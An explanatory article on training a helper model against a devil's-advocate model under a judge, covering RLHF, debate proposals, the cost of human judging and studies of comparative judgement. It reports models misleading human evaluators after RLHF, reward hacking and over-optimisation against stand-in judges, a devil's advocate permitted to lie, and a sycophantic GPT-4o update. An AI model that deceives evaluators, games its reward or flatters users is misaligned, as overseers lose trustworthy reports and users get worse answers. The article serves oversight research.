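# Training a helper model against a devil's-advocate model, with a human choosing the winner

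## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Training a helper model against a devil's advocate is a proposed way to teach AI systems tasks whose results people cannot easily grade. One model, the helper, gives an answer. A second model, the devil's advocate, earns a reward when the helper loses, either by attacking the helper's answer or by arguing for a rival one. A person, the judge, considers what both models produced and picks the winner, and that verdict determines which behaviour the training reinforces. The devil's advocate exposes mistakes made by the helper, which is the model people will later use. The scheme is a form of debate, a family of training games in which models argue before a judge. Researchers became interested in these games because the usual way of training models on human opinion works only if people can recognise a good answer.

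### Learning from human choices

That usual way is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to build a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

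The preferences usually come as pairwise judgements, in which a person sees two responses to the same request and says which is better, without scoring either. People often find this much easier than writing an ideal response themselves, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026). In one of its examples, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the person comparing the two prefers the second response.

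To turn such choices into scores, developers commonly assume that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. Liu and colleagues warn that the language model may otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model and get no better at the task.

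The data in this procedure record which response looked better to a person, not whether either response was correct. The difference hardly matters for a question like who the president of South Africa is, because anyone can look up the answer. It matters a great deal when the person cannot tell a good output from one that only looks good. Their choices then favour whatever made the output look good, the reward model learns to give that quality high scores, and training produces more of it.

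*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) shows this happening. After RLHF, human evaluators approved more of the model's outputs, but the outputs were not necessarily more correct, and the evaluators made more mistakes in assessing them. On a question-answering task, they marked more wrong arguments as right with complete confidence. On a programming task, they passed more faulty programs, mostly with 75% confidence. When the researchers trained models on a more accurate reward, the models became more correct and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

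If a mathematics problem has a known answer, or a program has tests to pass, developers can reward the model for passing the check instead of relying on human opinion. Lambert describes this as the newest kind of training applied to language models. But no test suite captures everything a coding model should do. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about their work at Google DeepMind, point out that such a model should write code that others can maintain, and should not pass its tests by subverting what the user wanted.

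Some tasks have no automatic check and no person competent to grade the result, and they will probably become more common. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike observes that AI progress lets models do increasingly difficult tasks but does not raise the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate. He expects RLHF to start failing when models can do tasks too difficult for people to evaluate reliably.

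### A program nobody can read in full

Leike's example is a language model that writes an entire code base. Suppose the owner of a small firm asks the helper for a payroll program and gets back several thousand lines of code. She cannot read all of it, but she can run it on a few ordinary weeks of data and see that the payslips look plausible. Under RLHF, she would have to choose between two such programs on roughly that basis.

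Now a devil's advocate examines the program and says it fails on a night shift from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. when the clocks go back. The employee works nine hours and the program pays for eight. The owner still cannot read the code, but she no longer has to search for the error herself. She can run that one case, count the hours and decide who is right.

The helper may reply that the employment contract pays by clock time, so eight hours is correct, and the owner would then have to check a clause in the contract. Or the devil's advocate may have named an input that the program handles correctly, which she will find out by running it.

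Leike generalizes from cases like this that evaluating something is easier than producing it, but he notes limits to this principle. A person who can confirm every bug a model shows her may still miss bugs that no model finds. If the only proof of a bug is a complicated test case, she may also need help judging the test case.

In RLHF, people already pick a winner. This scheme adds an opponent that is rewarded for showing the judge what is wrong with the answer she is evaluating.

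### Attacking an answer or offering another

The payroll dispute is an example of the attack form. The judge sees the request, the helper's answer, the criticism and sometimes the helper's reply, then decides whether the answer stands. The devil's advocate never has to write a payroll program. Geoffrey Irving, then at OpenAI, described the shortest version in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). A single language model can play both parts. It is rewarded for answering well when it writes the answer, and for disproving that answer when it writes the counterargument.

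Researchers now train large models this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the helper solves a mathematics problem, the devil's advocate criticises the solution, and a weaker language model stands in for the human judge. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI system supplying the feedback.) The judge must decide whether the final answer is correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning behind it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that at deployment the team would keep only the helper's first response.

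In the rival-answer form, each model defends its own answer. The owner would receive two payroll programs, along with each model's case for its own program and against the other, and choose one. Some researchers fix the sides in advance. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, for example, assigns each debater one of two answers to defend. Other researchers let the models choose their answers, even if both choose the same one.

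The owner's verdict means something different in each form. In the attack form she judges one program, and the helper can lose even if nobody could have written a better one. In the rival-answer form she compares two programs, and the winner may still be bad. For example, a program that mishandles the clock change should beat one that omits overtime altogether. But the rival-answer form suits questions that ask for the best of many options, where an answer can be poor without containing any error. If the helper recommends Alaska for a holiday, there is no input on which that answer fails, so the natural objection is to suggest a better destination.

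### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, described an early version of the proposal in *Advisor games*. He wanted a precise test of whether a machine-learning system is "understandable". He started from the idea that a person who understands why a decision is good can tell it from a bad one by looking at the explanations, without trying both. An image-recognition system would pass if it could convince a blind person that its output was right.

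The game has two advisors, a friendly one that tries to get the human a high payoff on some task and an adversarial one that tries to get her a low payoff. In medical diagnosis, for example, each would propose a different diagnosis, justify it, cite past cases and point out problems with the other's. The human does not know at the start of each round which advisor is which, but she can question both before accepting one of the two decisions. A solution consists of a friendly advisor and a procedure for the human that together secure a good payoff whatever the adversarial advisor does.

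Christiano presented the game as a standard for systems to meet, not as a way of training them. He expected other researchers to supply the adversaries, but he saw that a team skilled at building eloquent explainers could "solve" the game by telling the judge to believe the more eloquent advisor. Only an adversary built with the same skill would reveal that eloquence had nothing to do with being right. For the same reason, a helper model's win over a weak devil's advocate proves little.

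Christiano also found a defect in the game. Suppose the friendly advisor uses an algorithm that the judge already trusts. If the advisors disagree about its output, the judge can make them narrow their disagreement to smaller and smaller parts of the computation, until a single step is left that she can check. She will catch the liar every time, but she will only learn who ran the algorithm faithfully, and the game was meant to avoid having to trust algorithms. In the payroll case, she would know that the program came out of an approved procedure, but not whether it pays people correctly. Christiano considered several patches, such as keeping the judge ignorant of how the friendly advisor works, and called none of them very satisfactory.

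Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models to debate each other. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them said the most useful true thing. Each model is trained to maximise its chance of winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One model says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one model has nothing left to say that it expects to change the human's mind.

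The paper does not cite *Advisor games*. It traces debate to an attempt to understand amplification, another of Christiano's proposals, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for a model to answer. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he had been imagining one module to explain a model's answers, another to explain the explanations, and so on with no clear end. After AlphaGo, the Go program that reached very strong play with the help of search, it occurred to him that if each module looked for flaws in the previous one's output, the explanations would become a two-player game, which machine learning was already good at.

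The 2018 paper follows the same progression. People can demonstrate what they want for some tasks. For harder tasks, they can only recognise a good result when they see it, and RLHF works in these cases. For tasks that are harder still, people may not notice a flaw in an answer until a model points it out, and that criticism may contain a mistake that also needs pointing out. Irving and colleagues hoped that debate would continue this exchange of criticisms for as long as a question required. They supported this hope with an argument from complexity theory and a small experiment on images, and left debates in ordinary language for later.

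In the 2018 game, no model has the job of deceiving anyone. Both may give the same answer, and Irving and colleagues counted it an advantage that they were not explicitly training for deception. Not every later version keeps this choice. The attack form at Google DeepMind is closer to Christiano's older game, in which an adversarial advisor works against the human. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare their devil's advocate to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They accept that it may lie, because they mean to keep only the helper's answer. More therefore depends on the judge, who must reject good-sounding attacks on correct answers as well as accept sound attacks on wrong ones.

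People outside the laboratories have also had this idea. *A Proposal for AI Alignment* (Arne B, April 2023), listed on the forum LessWrong under *Aligned AI Proposals*, uses two "directly opposing models" to oversee the one that does the task. A "Police" model earns reward when the task model is punished, and a "Defendant" model earns reward when the task model is rewarded. A human rules only when the two disagree, and the one that loses is punished.

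A commenter on *A Proposal for AI Alignment* objected that the scheme assumes a trustworthy judge, and that anyone who could build one could apply the same method directly to the model doing the task. The author replied that the judge is a human, except in an optional early stage, and that the scheme aims to consult her rarely. This answers the objection, but she is consulted rarely only if the model in the wrong concedes, and the post doesn't specify how the penalty for conceding compares with the penalty for losing a ruling. If the penalties are equal, neither model has a reason to concede, and the human has to judge everything. Consulting her less often also doesn't make the remaining cases easier to judge. To make them easier, the author suggests having both models justify their positions, which brings the proposal back to debate.

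### Two claims to test

All these versions depend on opposition making the judgement easier. The owner of the firm should decide correctly more often after hearing the devil's advocate than after seeing the payroll program alone. Irving and colleagues stated the underlying claim as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said experiments would have to show whether it holds in a particular setting. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, acknowledged that people might be poor judges, because they are biased or because even the simplest disputed fact is beyond them.

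Training also requires the owner's judgement, with the devil's advocate's help, to be reliable enough to learn from. Suppose she is right in 60 cases out of 100 on her own and in 80 with a devil's advocate. That is a large improvement, but one verdict in five still rewards the wrong side. A long training run might average out random mistakes, but if the mistakes follow a pattern, such as a weakness for confident language, the models can learn the pattern and produce more of the cases in which she goes wrong. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied debate as a learning problem with a judge who sometimes errs, and showed that a small number of wrong verdicts can lead to a large error in what the model learns.

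## How are the two models trained, and where does the human come in?

In the attack form, training consists of a short contest repeated over many tasks. Kenton and colleagues run each round in these steps:

1. The helper receives a task, reasons in private and writes an answer.
2. The devil's advocate reads the task and the answer, reasons in private and writes a criticism.
3. In some versions, the helper then writes a rebuttal.
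4. The judge reads what both models wrote openly and votes on whether the helper's answer is correct. It does this eight times.
5. The helper receives a reward r, the fraction of the votes in its favour. The devil's advocate receives 1 − r.
6. The training algorithm updates both roles, making text that earned a high reward more likely.

In the payroll example, a language model could judge instead of the firm's owner. The devil's advocate objects that the night shift comes out an hour short, and the helper replies that the contract pays by clock time. If six of the eight votes go to the helper, it receives 0.75 and the devil's advocate receives 0.25.

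Training algorithms of this kind usually compare several attempts at the same task, so whether 0.75 is a good result depends on what the helper's other programs earned. If they averaged 0.5, training makes this program more likely, but if they averaged 0.9, training makes it less likely, even though it won. Similarly, a losing criticism that earned 0.25 is worth reinforcing if the other criticisms earned 0.1.

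All eight votes come from the same frozen model and differ only because the model generates its text partly at random. If it has a 75% chance of favouring the helper, a single vote gives a reward of 1 or 0, while the average of eight votes is usually within about 0.15 of 0.75. Averaging reduces this random variation but does not correct a bias that the votes share.

The two rewards always add up to one, which makes this a constant-sum reward. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define the payoffs in the same way: one player's is the probability that the judge accepts, and the other's is one minus that probability. Neither model can gain unless the other loses, so no bargain between them can raise both rewards. (Kenton and colleagues also deduct something for criticisms that are too long or badly formatted, so in practice the total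 can fall below one.)

The helper should therefore learn to write answers that survive the best available criticism. *RLAC* (2025), which trains a writing model against a critic, explains why that is a sensible aim. Let R(a, c) be 1 if answer a passes check c, and 0 if it fails. An answer is correct if it passes every check, which is the same as saying that

min over all c of R(a, c) = 1.

Nobody can test a payroll program on every possible input, so in *RLAC* the devil's advocate tries to find one on which the program fails, and an outside checker runs that one test. If the program fails, the devil's advocate earns 1 and the helper 0. If the program passes, or the test is invalid, the devil's advocate earns 0. This one test can stand in for testing every input only if the devil's advocate always finds a failure when there is one. A real devil's advocate will miss some failures, and the helper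 then earns a reward for a faulty program.

### One model in two roles

Kenton and colleagues use a single network for both roles, with a different prompt for each. According to *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains language models on two-player games, sharing weights this way saves memory and means that whenever the model improves in one role, it faces a stronger opponent in the other. Kenton and colleagues warn, however, that learning one role may interfere with learning the other. Separate networks would avoid that but double the memory needed.

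*RLAC* trains the helper and the critic as separate networks that start as copies of the same model. It also tested an untrained critic, but the share of that critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds of coding practice, because the helper learned to get past the critic's usual tests.

When one network plays both roles, training needs a separate average reward for each. Suppose helpers typically earn 0.75 and devil's advocates 0.25. Comparing both with a common average of 0.5 would reinforce mediocre answers, which usually score above it, and discourage decent criticisms, which usually score below it. *SPIRAL* therefore compares each result with the average for its own role.

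A cruder mistake removes the learning signal altogether. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) considers a symmetric game in which the same text counts as both players' move. The text earns r in one role and −r in the other, so when the algorithm puts both scores into one group, their effects on the text's probability cancel exactly. The attack form avoids this problem because the answer and the criticism are different texts.

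In Kenton and colleagues' set-up, each model's private reasoning is hidden from the judge and the opposing model. The helper can therefore look for weaknesses in its own answer without revealing them to the devil's advocate, and the devil's advocate can check a long calculation and report only the line that fails. But the judge loses some evidence. If the helper's reasoning while writing the payroll program included doubts about the clock change, the owner would never see them.

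### The last word

Without a rebuttal, the devil's advocate speaks last, so it can fit its criticism to the helper's answer, while the helper has to anticipate every objection. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see this as a clear advantage for the devil's advocate, but in some ways a welcome one, because the helper has to write an answer that is convincing without further defence. With a rebuttal, the helper speaks last and can correct false criticism, but it can also explain away criticism that is true.

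Another option is to have no last speaker. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), two models defended different answers to a question about a short story. Each wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. The judge read all four speeches, with the debaters in random order.

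### Crediting the right turn

A round with a rebuttal has three turns but only one verdict. If the helper wins, its program may have been good, the criticism may have been weak, or the rebuttal may have won the round despite a bad program. Rewarding every turn for the final result would eventually distinguish these cases, but slowly.

Kenton and colleagues deal with this by varying one turn at a time. For each task, they pick one of the three turns at random. Suppose they pick the criticism. The helper writes one payroll program, which stays fixed. The devil's advocate then writes four criticisms of it, each with its own rebuttal and verdict. If the criticisms receive rewards of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the average is 0.5. Training makes the first criticism more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the program and the rebuttals alone. Because all four criticisms are of the same program,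 the differences in reward come from the criticisms themselves, apart from some luck in the rebuttals and votes.

Much of the computation goes into turns that nobody will use after training. With two turns, only about half of each batch trains the helper's answer, and with three turns, only about a third does. Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the contest stable, so the helper took longer to reach its best performance than when it was trained alone.

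Arnesen and colleagues instead branch the debate each time the model in training has to speak. The model writes two speeches, and the debate continues separately from each. After two turns there are four endings. The value of an opening speech is the judge's average confidence in the speaker's side over the two endings that follow from it. One debate gives three comparisons, one between openings and two between second speeches.

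### Arguing over two sampled answers

Rohin Shah, who worked on the Google DeepMind experiments, has described a rival-answer version in which the same verdict trains both the arguing and the answering. A model first produces two outputs for one task, such as two payroll programs. Two arguers, usually copies of the same model, each defend one program. The judge picks the winning arguer, which earns +1, and the loser earns −1. The verdict also marks the winner's program as preferred and the loser's as rejected, and this preference pair trains the model that wrote them.

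One way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a reward model. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its starting point. If w is the winning output and l the losing one, it computes

m = β × [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))],

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an output, π₀ is the probability that the frozen copy gives to it, and β sets how strongly training resists moving away from the starting point. Training then minimises −log(1 / (1 + e^(−m))). This makes m larger, so the model becomes more likely to produce the winner relative to the loser. *RLAC* uses the same method in the attack form, pairing answers that survived their check with answers that failed.

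Shah first described the hope behind his version as giving the arguers an incentive to say which output is better. A reader objected that an arguer who cannot choose its side has an incentive to say its own output is better, whether or not it is. Shah agreed and corrected this to the hope that the two arguers will together bring out the relevant information, and that the judge will then choose the better output.

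He also suggested a version that would restore the original incentive, in which the first arguer chooses which program to defend and the second has to defend the other. If good programs are easier to defend than bad ones, the first arguer does best by choosing the good one. Both versions depend on the judge, who has to recognise the worse program despite a skilled defence when sides are assigned. If the first arguer can choose, it will learn to pick whichever program this judge is more likely to accept.

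### What the developers keep

Developers usually deploy only the helper's first answer, so a user who asks for a payroll program gets the program without the criticism, the rebuttal or the verdict. Irving and colleagues planned from the start that the deployed system could stop once the models had stated their answers.

When both roles share one network, discarding the devil's advocate only means no longer prompting the network to play that role. The network can still attack answers, and developers could use that ability again. Irving and colleagues suggested that a model might simulate a debate to strengthen its answer, and Shah suggested that a new debate could help audit an especially suspicious action.

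### What it would cost to ask people

So far a language model has done the judging, because human judging is slow and expensive. If a modest training run makes 100 updates, each based on 500 rounds, and a person needs ten minutes to read and judge a round, the judging takes about 8,300 hours. Lambert's textbook puts a single piece of human preference data at about $1 or more as of 2026, sometimes above $10, and the same judgement from a leading model at less than one cent.

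| | One verdict per round | Eight votes per round |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts needed | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| Human time | 8,300 hours | 67,000 hours |
| Human cost at $1 to $10 each | $50,000 to $500,000 | $400,000 to $4 million |
| Model cost at one cent each | $500 | $4,000 |

The low end of the human cost is optimistic, since few people competent to judge a payroll dispute will spend ten minutes on it for a dollar. The number of rounds is realistic. *RLAC* needed between 38,400 and 76,800 checks to train models to write short biographies about only 120 people, and 192,000 test runs to train a coding model. Arnesen and colleagues' procedure works out to about 10,000 verdicts in each of two stages of data collection, to train a fairly small model on one kind of question.

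A large laboratory could afford $500,000, but the delay is harder to avoid. Each update depends on verdicts about what the current model has just written, so training stops until they arrive. Fifty judges working in parallel would need 100 minutes for each update, and more than four working weeks for the whole run. Human judging becomes impractical for longer tasks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that one attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

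In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates, while people judged some of the same debates as a check. They expected training the predictor to take relatively little data because, under their assumptions, judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so the predictor would not have to be as capable as the debaters.

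Later researchers have used several kinds of stand-in for the human judge. Arnesen and colleagues stayed close to the 2018 plan by fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo on verdicts that people had given in earlier debate experiments. They had found the unmodified model overconfident and too agreeable. In consultancy, where one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it, the unmodified judge sided with the arguer 72% of the time, although the arguer was right only half the time. Kenton and colleagues gave written instructions to an existing small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and used no human verdicts during training. *RLAC* checked biographies against Wikipedia, which works only where such a reference exists.

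### When the stand-in's mistakes become the target

Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Two people given the same payroll dispute may disagree for reasons unrelated to the program. A model is more consistent, but its errors tend to be consistent too, and a long training run reinforces them instead of averaging them out.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised against a reward model that stands in for human judgement. Human verdicts were too expensive, so the researchers treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised a language model to score well on the smaller models. At first both scores rose. Then over-optimisation set in, and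 the small model's score kept rising while the true score peaked and fell, meaning that the language model was getting worse at the task.

The decline followed a regular pattern. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. When the researchers optimised by generating many responses and keeping the one with the highest score, the gain in true score was close to

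d × (α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. On this formula the gain is greatest at d = α / 2β, and at twice that distance nothing of it is left. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to searches over as many as 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results of searches over 60,000.

Gao and colleagues also tried the usual precaution, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Like stopping training early, it limited the damage but did not improve the true score the model could reach at a given distance from its starting point, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and they kept improving as more comparisons were added. Using four times as many comparisons helped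 substantially, but going over the same ones four times did not. They found no clean rule for how much a given amount of data would improve the results.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}).

When K is smaller, this is the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues saw early in their curves. When log M is smaller, the amount of data is the limit, and moving further from the starting model risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again treating a large reward model's scores as the true scores. The rule accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the best true score when the labels were exact, and about 95% when they were noisy.

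Because a logarithm grows very slowly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40% if it were exactly proportional to √(log M). A developer who can afford a few thousand human verdicts would therefore gain little from buying a hundred times as many. The rule still needs testing with human choices and full training runs, since Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written. It also assumes that all the comparisons are chosen in advance. A debate run instead collects fresh verdicts as the models change, but if those verdicts come from a frozen stand-in, they contain no new information about what people would have chosen.

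Over-optimisation has also affected a widely used product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model approve of almost anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says that the training run had looked healthy on the company's measures, but that a new reward signal had outweighed the main ones. The standard benchmarks looked good, and users in comparison tests preferred the new version. Expert testers reported that it "felt off", but no test before release measured excessive agreement.

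Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. They propose the devil's advocate for this purpose. When the helper writes an answer that exploits a weakness in the judge, the devil's advocate is rewarded for exposing it, which more old comparisons can't do. But the devil's advocate is rewarded by the same judge, so two models can now learn to exploit that judge's mistakes instead of one. Because of this, Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the criticisms.

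### What is left for people to do

When a model picks the winner, Brown-Cohen and Kenton have people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. The firm's owner would help set the rules instead of judging each payroll program. For example, she would help decide whether the judge should accept a program that follows the contract but underpays for the longer night, how many turns each side gets, and what counts as a valid test. These decisions apply to every round, so a badly worded rule does far more damage than one careless verdict.

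People can also judge a random sample of the rounds. If they judge 1,000 of the 50,000 and disagree with the stand-in on about 100, its rate of disagreement with people is about 10%, give or take two percentage points. At ten minutes a round, this takes 167 hours, compared with 8,300 for judging every round. The sample should cover the whole run, because the models keep changing and a stand-in that judges early arguments well may judge later ones badly. People should also check which rounds they disagreed about. Scattered disagreements are less worrying than a pattern, such as the stand-in repeatedly choosing the weaker case when it is written in capital letters.

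But the stand-in can agree with people and still be wrong. The auditors read the same answer and criticism as the stand-in, so an argument that fools one may fool the other. The GPT-4o update passed its comparison tests because people liked it. To find errors that people and the stand-in share, auditors need something that neither had during the debate, such as a known answer, a week of a specialist's time, or the payslips from the night the clocks went back.

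## Why might choosing a winner be easier than grading an answer?

Choosing a winner might be easier than grading an answer for two reasons, which discussions of debate often conflate. The first is that people compare things more reliably than they score them. The second is that an opponent gives the judge information she would not have found on her own. The two reasons need separate evidence, because only the second distinguishes debate from RLHF.

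### From choices to scores

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it. These impressions vary around a typical value, which is the item's place on a psychological scale. When comparing two items, the person prefers whichever makes the better impression at the time. If the items are far apart on the scale, the same one almost always wins, but if they are close together, the result often changes. The proportion of choices going each way therefore shows how far apart the two items are.

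Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, use the simplest version of Thurstone's model. If w(A) and w(B) are the qualities of two items, and the noise in a comparison follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((w(A) − w(B)) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. It is the formula that developers use to fit reward models, and it has a simpler form. If each item has a strength p, equal to e raised to the power of its score, then

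P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

Suppose judges prefer payroll program A to program B in 75% of comparisons, and B to C in 75%. In the Bradley–Terry model, A is three times as strong as B and B is three times as strong as C, so A is nine times as strong as C and should beat it 90% of the time. In Thurstone's model, each gap is 0.67σ, so the gap between A and C is 1.35σ and A should beat C 91% of the time. Either model lets us predict this result without comparing A with C directly. But both models place every item on a single scale, so neither can represent judges who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

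Comparison also removes differences in how people use a scale. Suppose a rater gives a program of quality q the score a + bq, where a is her generosity and b is how widely she spreads her scores. A generous rater may give a faulty program 7 out of 10 while a strict one gives a sound program 6. If one rater compares programs A and B, the gap between her two scores is

(a + bq(A)) − (a + bq(B)) = b(q(A) − q(B)).

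When a rater compares two programs, her generosity cancels out, and as long as b is positive, her choice depends only on which program is better. Raters can still differ in taste, since one may care about readable code and another about clear payslips.

However, a choice between two programs carries at most one bit of information, while a score out of 100 can carry more than six. Choices also don't show whether either program is any good, because adding ten points to every score in either model leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

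### Do people compare better than they score?

Shah and colleagues tested this on seven tasks, each given to 100 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Some people answered each question with a number. The others saw the questions in pairs and said which had the larger answer. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons so they could mark both groups the same way. Five of the tasks had known answers.

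| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Comparing two things was more accurate than scoring them on every task, and much faster. If people compared by privately scoring each one, the error rates should have been about the same, so people seem to do something different when they compare.

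The spelling task is most like judging a program, because a reader has to find the mistakes before she can say which paragraph has more. Comparing helped only a little there. People were still wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparison works well when people can see the difference directly, as with two circles.

Choosing a winner gives less information than grading, and whether its greater accuracy makes up for this depends on the task. Shah and colleagues showed that the error in the final estimates shrinks at the same rate with either method as judgements accumulate, so comparison is better only if its noise is low enough. They recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers.

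Experts also agree with each other more when they compare than when they score. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists both score and compare Chinese paintings. Their agreement was 0.795 when they compared and 0.697 when they scored, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The researchers still needed the scores to say how good the paintings were, since the comparisons gave only their order.

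The advantage is smaller for model output. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to judge the same machine translations in three ways. The figures below show how much the translators agreed, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
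|---|---|---|
| Mark the errors in one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Pick the better of two translations | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Mark the errors in two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

Asking translators only to pick the better of two versions barely raised agreement. Agreement rose most when they saw both versions and also marked the errors in each. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes the decision clearer, while translators who only pick a winner have to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once.

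Two studies of chatbot answers found very different levels of agreement between scores and comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators scored two answers and then said which they preferred. The gap between the scores correlated at 0.90 with the preference. When two answers had the same score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparing picked up differences that a five-point scale missed. But in *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), one group scored 500 pairs of answers and a separate group compared them. The scores implied the same result as the direct comparison (first answer, second answer or a tie) only 41% of the time. Given how often each method produced each result, chance alone would give about 33%.

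Differences between the studies explain much of this gap. Wang and colleagues had the same people score and compare the answers, so an annotator who had just scored one answer higher had a reason to prefer it. They also averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the most disputed pairs. Bansal and colleagues counted it as a mismatch when one format produced a tie and the other a winner. But even when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. In one of their examples, changing the question changed what people valued. The people comparing two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while the people scoring them marked the denser one down for its density.

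People also disagree with each other when they compare. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's choice matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on the direction and strength of preferences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.489 in their raw data and 0.878 after they removed outlying judgements and unclear cases. Reward models they trained on ratings and on comparisons performed about equally well on a standard benchmark, scoring 93.0 and 92.7 out of 100. Their best model used both and scored 94.1.

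Comparison is therefore a sensible way to collect opinions. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as secondary data. But most of these studies measure whether people agree, and people can agree on the wrong choice. Two people might both prefer a payroll program that underpays the night shift because neither noticed the error.

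### Checking a fault that someone else has found

An opponent can help with that problem by doing the searching. If a shift can start at any of the 525,600 minutes in a year and last any whole number of minutes up to 12 hours, there are about 378 million possible shifts. The firm's owner cannot try them all, but she can try the one the devil's advocate names.

A fault can be hard to judge even when it is easy to locate. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in which one model says that the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1729. The other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. A judge who understands none of the terms can't tell which model is right until they narrow their dispute to a step she can check.

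The difficulty of judging also depends on the question the judge is asked. Kenton and colleagues ask the judge whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. If the devil's advocate exposes a bad step, the answer may still be right by luck, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. That is much harder than confirming the bad step, and the researchers accept that it removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. An owner who asks whether a program pays every shift correctly doesn't have this difficulty, because one wrong payslip proves that it doesn't.

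### What a limited judge can decide

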